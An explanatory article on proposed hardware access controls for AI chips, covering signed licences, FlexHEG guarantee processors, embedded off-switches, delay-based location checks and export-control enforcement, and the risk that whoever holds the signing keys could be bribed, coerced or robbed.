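# Hardware access controls on AI chips and the capture or coercion of those who hold the keys

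## AI chips, digital signatures and the idea of governing compute

Hardware access controls on AI chips would let a chip run, or run as part of a large cluster, only with a valid digital permission. Most are still only proposals. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Because the controls would be part of the chip, an authority could restrict large training runs in any country where the chips ended up. The power to sign or withhold permissions would also become very valuable, so others would have reason to bribe, threaten or rob the people who held it.

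### Why training takes thousands of chips

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip originally designed to draw images. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network involves much the same work, so AI researchers turned to GPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to that switch. The report, by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and several research institutes, is a common starting point for arguments about governing AI through computing power, or "compute".

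Training a leading AI model takes far more than one chip. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. One H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so it would need about 3,000 years to reach that threshold alone. By early 2024 Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. At full speed that cluster would reach the threshold in about two months, but in practice it would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

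The chips also need fast links to one another. Each chip training a model handles a share of the data or of the model itself, and the chips repeatedly exchange results. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so developers usually put the chips in one site with high-bandwidth networking. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even when its parts are in different places.

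Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and building larger clusters.

Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users takes many more, and by 2024 running models already took up most of the world's AI compute. But because each copy can run on a small cluster, a limit on cluster size restricts training a new model much more than running an existing one, including a stolen one.

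### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable when it is concentrated in large clusters. By their figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Planners and power companies know about these buildings, and satellites can photograph them. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite photographs do not show which computations a data centre is running. Spreading training over many smaller sites would make it even harder to detect.

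For access controls, excludability matters most. Whoever possesses a chip can keep everyone else off it, if necessary by disconnecting the power or the network, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot give the same capacity to another. Data and algorithms behave quite differently, since a published method costs almost nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. (RSA is now in a federal standard for digital signatures, and it comes up again below.)

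Compute is also easier to quantify than human talent. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed, but nobody has a comparable way to add up researchers. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies. The most advanced chip factories rely on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company. In the early 2020s, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. If a handful of firms adopted a mechanism, it would reach most new chips. Those market shares may have changed since, however, and export restrictions give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

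The report grades the inputs to AI on each property. Compute gets "high" on all four, and no other input gets "high" on any. The grades are judgements, not measurements, but the contrast between compute and inputs that people can copy is hard to dispute. The argument is weaker when it links compute to danger. As algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, and some specialised models could be dangerous at a small scale. Sastry and colleagues concede both points. Compute offers a way to control the largest projects for as long as the most capable models need the largest clusters.

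### Where export controls stop

Excludability has a catch: it follows possession. Once a buyer has installed a chip, the power to unplug it belongs to the buyer.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it requires an export licence (a legal permit, not a digital one) for a list of destinations that has changed several times. A further rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, covers chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold given in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using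 data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

These rules also cover re-exports and transfers after the first sale. But they bind people, and the new rule applies to them based on what they know at the time of a transaction. The chip runs as well for a smuggler as for a lawful buyer, so in practice the control stops at the point of sale. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip after export. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China.

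CNAS proposed to fill the gap with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its attached hardware that report on or restrict how the chip is used. Its paper compares them to the iPhone's hardware, which stops users from installing unauthorised applications long after Apple has sold the phone.

### How a chip can check who gave permission

In the simplest hardware access control, a chip checks for a signed message each time it powers up and does no work until it finds one. Published designs are more complex and allow a set amount of work or time, but they rely on the same check.

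A digital signature is the electronic counterpart of a handwritten one. According to *Digital Signatures*, a short guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The method in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) uses a pair of matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The authority keeps the private key, or signing key, secret. Anyone may know the public key, and the maker stores a copy of it in chip 4417. To give permission, the authority writes "chip 4417 may start" and runs the text through a hash function, which reduces any message to a short number called a digest. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, and sends the message and signature together. The chip computes the digest of the message it received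 and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the digest.

A toy version of RSA, one of the algorithms in the standard, shows how anyone can use a public number to check a signature that only the holder of a secret number could have made. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest of the message is 4.

- The authority computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
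- The chip computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the digest, so the chip starts.
- If somebody edits the message to name another chip, the digest changes, say to 5. The signature still yields 4, and the check fails.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret 7. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split those. Real schemes also scramble and pad the digest before signing it.

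Digital signatures are secure only if the private key stays secret and the underlying mathematics holds. NIST warns that the security of the whole system depends on keeping the key secret, and that following the standard does not make a particular product secure. The mathematics looks less settled than it did a year ago. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. The choice of algorithm matters more here than in most places, because a chip whose designers have fixed the checking method in permanent circuitry cannot change its algorithm with a software update, as a website can.

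A valid signature also stays valid, so an owner could save Monday's message and present it again on Tuesday. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used only once. Chip 4417 generates a random number at each start and sends it to the authority, which includes it in the message before signing. When the reply arrives, the chip checks that the signature is valid and that the number is the one it just generated. On Tuesday, it would reject Monday's message because the number in it is Monday's.

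The example so far assumes that the chip carries out the check. The instructions for the check are normally in firmware, which NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) describes as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. If the firmware lacked the check, the authority's signature would be irrelevant. The standard defence is secure boot, which also uses signatures. As Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains, a small trusted part of the hardware checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run, and each later piece is checked in the same way. For an AI chip, the maker normally signs the firmware.

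Secure boot protects the chip from false firmware, but it doesn't let a distant authority check what the chip is running. Attestation does, by having the chip sign a statement about its own identity and firmware. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the general scheme in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Each stage of start-up measures the next one before running it, typically by taking a digest of its code. The device signs the measurements and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with reference values and reports the result to whoever must decide whether to trust the device. In attestation, the private key is inside the chip, and every H100 has its own. Attestation also uses nonces, which the verifier supplies. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) explains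 that the nonce's presence in the evidence shows that the device produced the evidence for this particular check. Nvidia's verification software reports whether the nonce in the evidence matches the one supplied, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*.

With attestation, the authority could refuse to sign a start message until chip 4417 had proved which firmware it was running. Nvidia already offers attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. This does not identify the person using the chip or, without some further mechanism, the country the chip is in. Somebody also has to choose the reference values that define what Birkholz and colleagues call "a good state (for some value of 'good')", and Nvidia publishes those values for its own chips.

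### Owner, maker and authority

Three parties are involved with chip 4417, and discussions of "control over chips" often conflate them. The owner possesses the chip and may well rent its use to an AI developer. The maker here means the company that designs the chip and signs its firmware. A different company usually fabricates it. The authority decides whether the chip may run, and signs the message.

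The owner, the authority and the maker each have a power that the other two lack. The owner can switch the chip off, but cannot start it without a message from the authority. The authority can withhold that message even if it is on another continent, but it has no way to seize the hardware or stop the owner from switching it off. The maker may never see the data centre or any particular permission, but it can sign new firmware, which could contain a different check or accept a different authority's key.

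On the iPhone, Apple is both maker and authority, and the owner is the customer. For AI chips, the authority might be the maker, a government agency, an international body, or several parties at once. Sastry and colleagues discuss a scheme in which a risky training run would need the consent of more than one party. *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge summary of their report, calls this a "start switch" that would allow a digital veto.

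Whatever the arrangement, chip 4417 only compares numbers. The result is the same whether an official signed after a careful review, for a bribe or under threat, or a thief signed with a stolen key. If the official refuses to sign, for whatever reason, the chip stays idle. This raises the question of who controls the signer.

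## How a chip can be made to need permission to run

In the example of chip 4417, the authority signed one message at start-up and had no control over the chip after that. In the published designs, permission expires. A signed message, or licence, lets the chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time. After that, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a licence that expires is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. The authority that issues the licence can stop the chip by not renewing it. The chip also stops if the authority's server has failed or the authority no longer exists.

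Two reports from January 2024 brought the idea into AI policy. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from running unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date operating licence. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, called a similar scheme offline licensing. The chip's owner can get a licence by any route, even email, and load it locally, so the chip needs no network connection.

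### Offline licensing in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step.) The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key.

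Once secure boot has checked the firmware, the chip looks in its memory for a licence and tests it in four ways:

- The device ID in the licence must match the chip's own. Otherwise one licence could serve thousands of chips.
- The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
- The allowance must be a reasonable number, and not, for instance, a negative one.
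- The signature must match both the file and the regulator's public key.

If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting more licences and does not compute. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The paper gives no clock speed, but the licence would last about 6.8 days at an assumed 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second), or 11.6 days at 1 GHz.

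Suppose the owner of a 20,000-chip cluster of H100s wanted to reach the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would take about two months at full speed. Each chip would use eight of these licences and part of a ninth, and the whole cluster would need roughly 170,000. A regulator could stop the run within a week, even halfway through, as long as the owner had no spare licences. Petrie therefore suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators ask for attested proof that chips have used their old ones.

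A shorter licence makes a refusal take effect sooner, but the design limits how short it can be. The chip has to keep a record of the licences it has used, in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie prefers to use eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years at 6.8 days a licence. Alternatively, the chip can send the regulator a new random number at each start, as chip 4417 did. That avoids using up fuses, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart. Restarts are a problem in the basic design too, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence.

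Petrie meters clock cycles because they track time in use, a simple basis for regulation, and because every AI chip can already count them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list other quantities from the RAND paper that a licence could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent between chips. Clock cycles and energy rise with almost any use of the chip, but data sent between chips rises mainly when many chips share a job. A licence that metered this data would therefore most restrict large training runs and models too big for one chip.

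When its licence runs out, a chip can slow down instead of halting. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that in the RAND version, the chip falls back to 1% of its computing performance. At that rate, the 20,000-chip cluster would need about 16 years to do two months' work. An owner who lost a licence through error or malice could still run small jobs, but a company that served millions of users from those chips would be hardly better off than if they had halted.

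Petrie does not say who should issue the licences, except that it should probably not be the chipmakers, who would have a commercial reason to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had signed. But the regulator's public key is in the firmware, which the maker signs, so the maker could change whose licences the chip accepts by signing firmware that contains a different key.

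Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could have the mechanism within a year. Nvidia's public description of the H100 suggested that the chip already had the necessary security features, but didn't specify how much secure memory it had to spare. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years for a harder task, building a module secure enough to rely on even when an owner is determined to get round it.

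Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, separates the two standards. In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness:

- "currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products;
- "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research;
- those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype;
- "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

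Cryptographic licensing that builds on the security features of commercial chips is graded "near-term". A version that could withstand a state that has the chip is graded "requires R&D", as is licensing enforced by new hardware. The grades are one author's reading of the published literature, with the more cautious view taken where sources disagreed. Work inside chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

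### Limits on the links between chips

A licence that counts clock cycles applies equally to a weather simulation and a frontier training run. Other designs restrict how many chips can work together, without limiting what a single chip can do. Because large training runs depend on fast links between chips, this restriction could leave most smaller users unaffected.

Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set" of chips that arrive assembled into a pod and are approved in advance to exchange data at full speed only with each other. Links outside the pod are slow. One version, which Ansari traces to a request for comment from the US export-control bureau, would limit these links to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Nvidia's links between H100s carry up to 900 gigabytes a second.

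The fixed set is unusual among these designs because nobody has to sign anything for a pod to keep running after it leaves the factory, so there is no signer to bribe or threaten. But large clusters lose chips to ordinary failure, and somebody has to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether there is a secure way to change which chips belong to a pod. If there is, whoever can approve replacements becomes a key holder.

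They also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can link with, which keeps an authority involved throughout. Each chip carries a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of other chips before exchanging data with them. Changing the cap requires authorisation from a trusted body, such as a regulator. A university might get a cap of 100 chips and an approved AI company 100,000. The chips check the cap periodically and cut their links if the authority has lowered it, so the authority could break up a cluster while leaving every chip in it usable.

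Both versions rely on the constant exchange of data in ordinary training. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps and combine the copies only occasionally, so slow links delay training much less. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 this way had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

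That is well short of the largest models, and the research that Ansari cites does not settle whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. But the less data training has to send over links, the lower a link limit has to be, and the more it interferes with scientific computing that also relies on fast links. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate supercomputing. Ansari grades link limits built into chips as "speculative" and limits on cluster size in the surrounding infrastructure as "near-term".

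O'Gara and colleagues expect low-communication training to weaken licensing less. Under offline licensing, each chip needs its own licence, whether it is in a hall with 20,000 others or alone in another country.

### FlexHEG: rules enforced by a second processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let a chip enforce rules about the computations it runs. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the concept, and he, Petrie and others developed it in a three-part report for ARIA, a British research-funding agency. Each AI chip would share a secure enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that stands between it and the outside world. The designers want the guarantee processor to be open-source, so that rival states could inspect it for hidden functions.

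In the strongest arrangement, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) call an "interlock" in *Part II* of the report, all data and instructions reach the AI chip through the guarantee processor, which can therefore monitor or block them without relying on the AI chip. They consider the network interface card, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, a promising place for the guarantee processor. These cards already handle most of the traffic between machines, many contain processors and encryption hardware, and a company other than the chipmaker can supply them.

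The enclosure protects both processors from interference. If it is tamper-evident, an intrusion leaves a mark that inspectors can find later, which is enough for checking how a chip has been used. Guaranteeing how it will be used requires an enclosure that responds to a detected intrusion by wiping the secret keys and perhaps also destroying the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An authority with signing power over FlexHEG chips could stop them from running but could not trigger their self-destruction.

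One possible rule is a cap on the total computation that goes into a model. To enforce it, each guarantee processor must track how much work other chips have contributed to the data it receives, without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the messages carried only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each message instead carries a list with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Even for a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes. Once the total reached the cap, the guarantee processor would block further work.

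The same hardware could limit which chips can exchange data. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor identifies the other chips it needs to send data to. It requests permission from an outside authority and receives an approval certificate and those chips' public keys. It then encrypts its traffic so that only the approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over Nvidia's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. In a decentralised variant, each processor looks up the keys in a local table and needs no approval, so designers can choose whether this part of the system depends on an outside authority.

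The distinction in FlexHEG that matters most for who holds power is between rules and licences. A rule normally applies to every device in the same way, so whoever writes the rules cannot easily single out one company or country, but whoever issues licences can. Petrie and colleagues call licences "discretionary" for this reason, but still see a use for them because an authority may need to act on facts that a chip cannot observe, such as a failed audit or a breach of the law. An authority could require a licence for all use of the chip, for training above a certain size, or for a particular training run.

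In practice, enforcing new rules also requires licences. The guarantee processor accepts a new set of rules only if the right parties, possibly several, have signed it, but an owner can avoid the new rules by not installing them. Petrie and Aarne propose a periodic licence that names the oldest acceptable version of the rules, so that a chip with an older version stops. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make more work for everyone. An update can also change who may approve later updates, so a group that gained control of the process once could give itself permanent power to approve them.

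Dalrymple's original plan would have avoided much of this. Devices would have checked compliance with every rule on the chip itself and reported nothing, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also have restricted what future rules could require. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot detect what someone intends to do with its output, and nobody can yet define many safety properties, or a term like "backdoor", precisely enough for a machine to check. They also saw little guarantee that the people who set the rules would accept limits on their own power.

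All that remains of that protection is an optional baseline ruleset, a minimum that the chip always allows, such as work on a small cluster. It resembles RAND's 1% fallback, but it could permit whole categories of work at full speed. The drawback is that the authority could not force owners to fix a mistake in the baseline later.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker starts work. Adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four of those years, and the rest would be spent waiting for the old chips to become uncompetitive. Retrofitting existing machines might take two to four years if it went smoothly. Ansari grades FlexHEG "requires R&D" and notes that nobody has built the full architecture or tested it against physical attack. Ansari also thinks a single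 guarantee processor would be easier to protect than a mechanism spread across the chip, but would be a single point of failure.

### Embedded off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design that spreads the permission check across the whole chip. Thousands of tiny "security blocks" sit among the ordinary circuits. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and does it only while it has permission.

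Each block works independently and starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce of 128 random bits, which the chip's owner passes to the authority. The authority signs and returns a licence valid only for that nonce. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance and begins work, using one unit per operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops, and calculations that depend on it produce wrong results. Because each licence is tied to a new random number, the blocks need no permanent record of old licences, which avoids the eFuse problem.

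Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once a designer adds proper protection to each one. Blocks twice as large would still take up only about 1% of the chip.

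Petrie's design builds the authority's public key into the circuit, so nobody can replace the authority with a firmware update, as the chipmaker could under offline licensing. This is true even if the authority has lost control of its key. The signature method is equally permanent. The main design uses ECDSA, a widely used algorithm based on elliptic curves, but Petrie recommends mixing in blocks that use other methods, some resistant to quantum computers and some with no cryptography. The advice looks sensible after the joint statement of December 2026 on weaknesses in internet cryptography.

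Embedded off-switches also "require R&D" on Ansari's scale. Ansari rates remote disablement in general as "requires R&D" technically but "speculative" politically, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could switch off.

In these papers, the designers concede that their mechanisms could fail through flaws in firmware or circuits, physical tampering, supply-chain sabotage, advances in code-breaking or theft of the signing keys. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures now available, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

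### Two billion signatures a day

None of the designs settles who should decide. Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches puts the question outside its scope, and mentions domestic regulators and parties to an international agreement as candidates. But a footnote in it contains the figures for working out how much signing the authority would have to do. It assumes 1,000 blocks on each chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day:

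1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion signatures a day

Over five years these factors give about 3.6 trillion licences, or about 23,000 a second. The paper's total is 36 trillion, which is ten times too high. The mistake does not affect the footnote's point that a random 128-bit number will practically never repeat. The larger total would be right for chips with 10,000 blocks, the number used to estimate chip area, but the authority would then have to sign about 230,000 licences a second.

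Offline licensing requires far fewer signatures. A million chips that each used a 10¹⁵-cycle licence every 6.8 days would need about 147,000 signatures a day, or fewer than two a second. About 300 officials, each working eight hours a day and spending one minute per licence, could look at every one. Reviewing two billion a day at the same pace would take more than four million people.

One decision could cover all 1,000 blocks on a chip, but that would still mean two million decisions a day and require more than 4,000 reviewers. In practice, officials would decide which owners and chips to approve, for what purposes and for how long. A program would check each request against those decisions and sign or refuse it automatically. The program would need access to the signing key day and night, so the authority could not lock the key in a safe between uses.

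Whoever sets the automated signer's policy would then hold the real authority. An official could use it by editing the list of approved owners, without ever touching the key, and the engineers who guard the key may never know which requests the signer approves. If the official removed a company from the list, its chips would begin to stop within about half a day. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, so that owners can restore a broken connection before their chips shut down. Licences of that length would also give the company more time to challenge its removal.

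## What today's chips and laws already do

Nvidia's data-centre chips can already prove their identity, and Nvidia has begun to collect reports of where they are. As far as public evidence shows, no AI chip on sale needs an outside authority's permission to run. Proving identity, reporting location and controlling whether a chip runs are separate functions. A chip in a country where it should not be can still prove that it is genuine, and it can report its location and keep running.

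### Proof of identity

Nvidia's chips already have secure boot and attestation, two of the parts that an access control would need. Nvidia built attestation for another purpose. It is part of Confidential Compute, a set of features that lets customers who rent a chip hide their data from the company that runs the machine. Attestation lets the customer check that the chip is genuine before sending any data. The chip's owner usually wants to help, because the proof attracts business.

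Export control reverses those interests. The owner may now want to deceive, and has physical access to the chip for as long as that takes. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design Confidential Compute to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Such attackers might be able to extract a chip's private key, which could then let another device impersonate that chip. Attestation is therefore good evidence when the owner is honest or has modest means, but much weaker evidence when the owner is a state with the chip in a laboratory.

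### Two products that held back computing

Chipmakers have already sold processors with locked features, though for business reasons. Intel launched Intel On Demand in 2023 with a new generation of its Xeon server processors. Some circuits, such as those that speed up encryption and data compression, could stay off until the buyer paid for them. The buyer then received a signed file made for that one processor, and the processor checked the signature before turning the feature on.

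Intel's file is similar to the licence file in Petrie's offline licensing scheme, which also names one device and carries a signature, but much less depends on Intel's. A processor without the file lacks only the feature that the file unlocks. Once a customer has bought a feature outright, it stays on, so Intel cannot withhold it later.

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining went further, because it slowed work that the chip could otherwise do. In early 2021, when miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised the calculation used to mine Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia said a check between the card's driver software, its firmware and the chip would stop anyone from removing the limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that lifted the limit on some cards.

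The limiter was a rule in the FlexHEG designers' sense, rather than a licence, because it treated every card alike and nobody had to approve a particular owner's work. It still depended entirely on the maker, and one careless release was enough to undo it. The miners trying to get round it wanted a better return on a consumer product, and they were far weaker opponents than a government that wants to train a frontier model.

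### What a reply time proves

Governments want to know where AI chips are because smugglers have moved a large but uncertain number of them. A June 2025 CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to say with confidence whether smuggling supplies a few laboratories or a large part of an industry.

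Delay-based location verification could narrow that uncertainty. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time sets a limit on how far away it can be:

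maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The real distance will be shorter still, since cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and the chip both take time to respond.

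Whether locating a chip to within 1,500 km is good enough depends on how far away the restricted territory is. The nearest parts of the Chinese mainland and of Hainan island are almost 2,000 km or more from Singapore, so a single 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out both. For a data centre 150 km from a border, the reply would have to arrive within 1 millisecond to show that the chip had not crossed, even with a landmark next door. Readings from several landmarks narrow down the location, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

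*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely. Even then, the method is accurate only to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond. An error of 20 miles seldom matters for telling Malaysia from China, but it is too large to tell one data centre from its neighbour.

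An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its replies. Making it look nearer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that very fast private connections could do so. Under the formula, this is a danger when the verifier assumes the speed of an ordinary internet route, because a chip on an unusually direct line could be outside the circle the verifier draws. If the verifier instead assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the bound holds against any connection, but the circle is larger and less informative.

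Neither bound helps if another device answers with a copy of the chip's key, or if an adversary has taken over the landmark, which times the responses. The method also gives no information about a chip still in its crate, because the chip cannot respond until somebody installs it and connects it to a network. If the chip were stolen between the port and the data centre, the only sign would be the lack of a response.

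The check has these weaknesses, but it would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald give estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Even if smugglers can defeat the check with effort, it may be worth that much if it makes smuggling slower and more expensive.

### Inspectors, parcels and paperwork

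Avellar, an independent researcher, and Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared delay measurement with nine other methods that could be in place within about a year. Six of the ten check where chips are, two check who buys them and two check what customers use them for. They rate only three as highly effective: delay measurement, on-site inspections and random requests to return chips. They give their lowest rating to tracing export documents and to comparing a buyer's declared purpose with its known line of business. These ratings are judgements, and nobody yet uses three of the methods to enforce export controls: delay measurement, return requests and audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer.

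Inspections show why no single check is enough. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. In the case CNAS described, inspectors in Malaysia saw real chips, but the smuggler later shipped them elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that equipment works, and a powered-on chip can also attest its identity.

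Instead of sending an inspector, BIS could issue a return request. It would choose serial numbers at random from a register and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were already in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners looks small, because chips fail and need replacing anyway. One study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year.

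When chips are selected at random, a small number of requests can expose a large diversion. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 200 of 2,000 chips. Each request has a 90% chance of missing them, so the chance that 20 requests all miss them is about 12% (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), which leaves an 88% chance of exposure. If the owner had moved only 20 chips, the chance of exposure from 20 requests would be less than one in five.

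The method also needs a register of who owns which chip, which BIS does not have, and staff abroad who can recognise a forgery. BIS already struggles with a small budget and outdated computer systems. Avellar and Grunewald think the gap would remain even if the bureau received the $450 million that the administration wants for it in fiscal year 2027. They therefore want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking.

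All ten methods produce evidence of a violation, but none stops a chip. Enforcement then depends on an investigator and a court, often in a country where the United States has no police powers.

### Identifying a chip without a stored key

In a study published in May 2026, Tee and Happel address the problem of copied keys. No two manufactured chips are exactly alike, and their small physical differences affect how their circuits behave. If a server could recognise a chip by those differences, an attacker would have no stored key to extract.

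The test has the chip's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the counter's value when its turn comes. The order of their turns varies from chip to chip, so the recorded values form a fingerprint. The server supplies a number, called a seed, that changes which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for every seed. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. Later, a trusted server would send an unused seed, compare the answer with its records and time the reply. Because each check would use a new seed, an owner could not reuse a saved answer.

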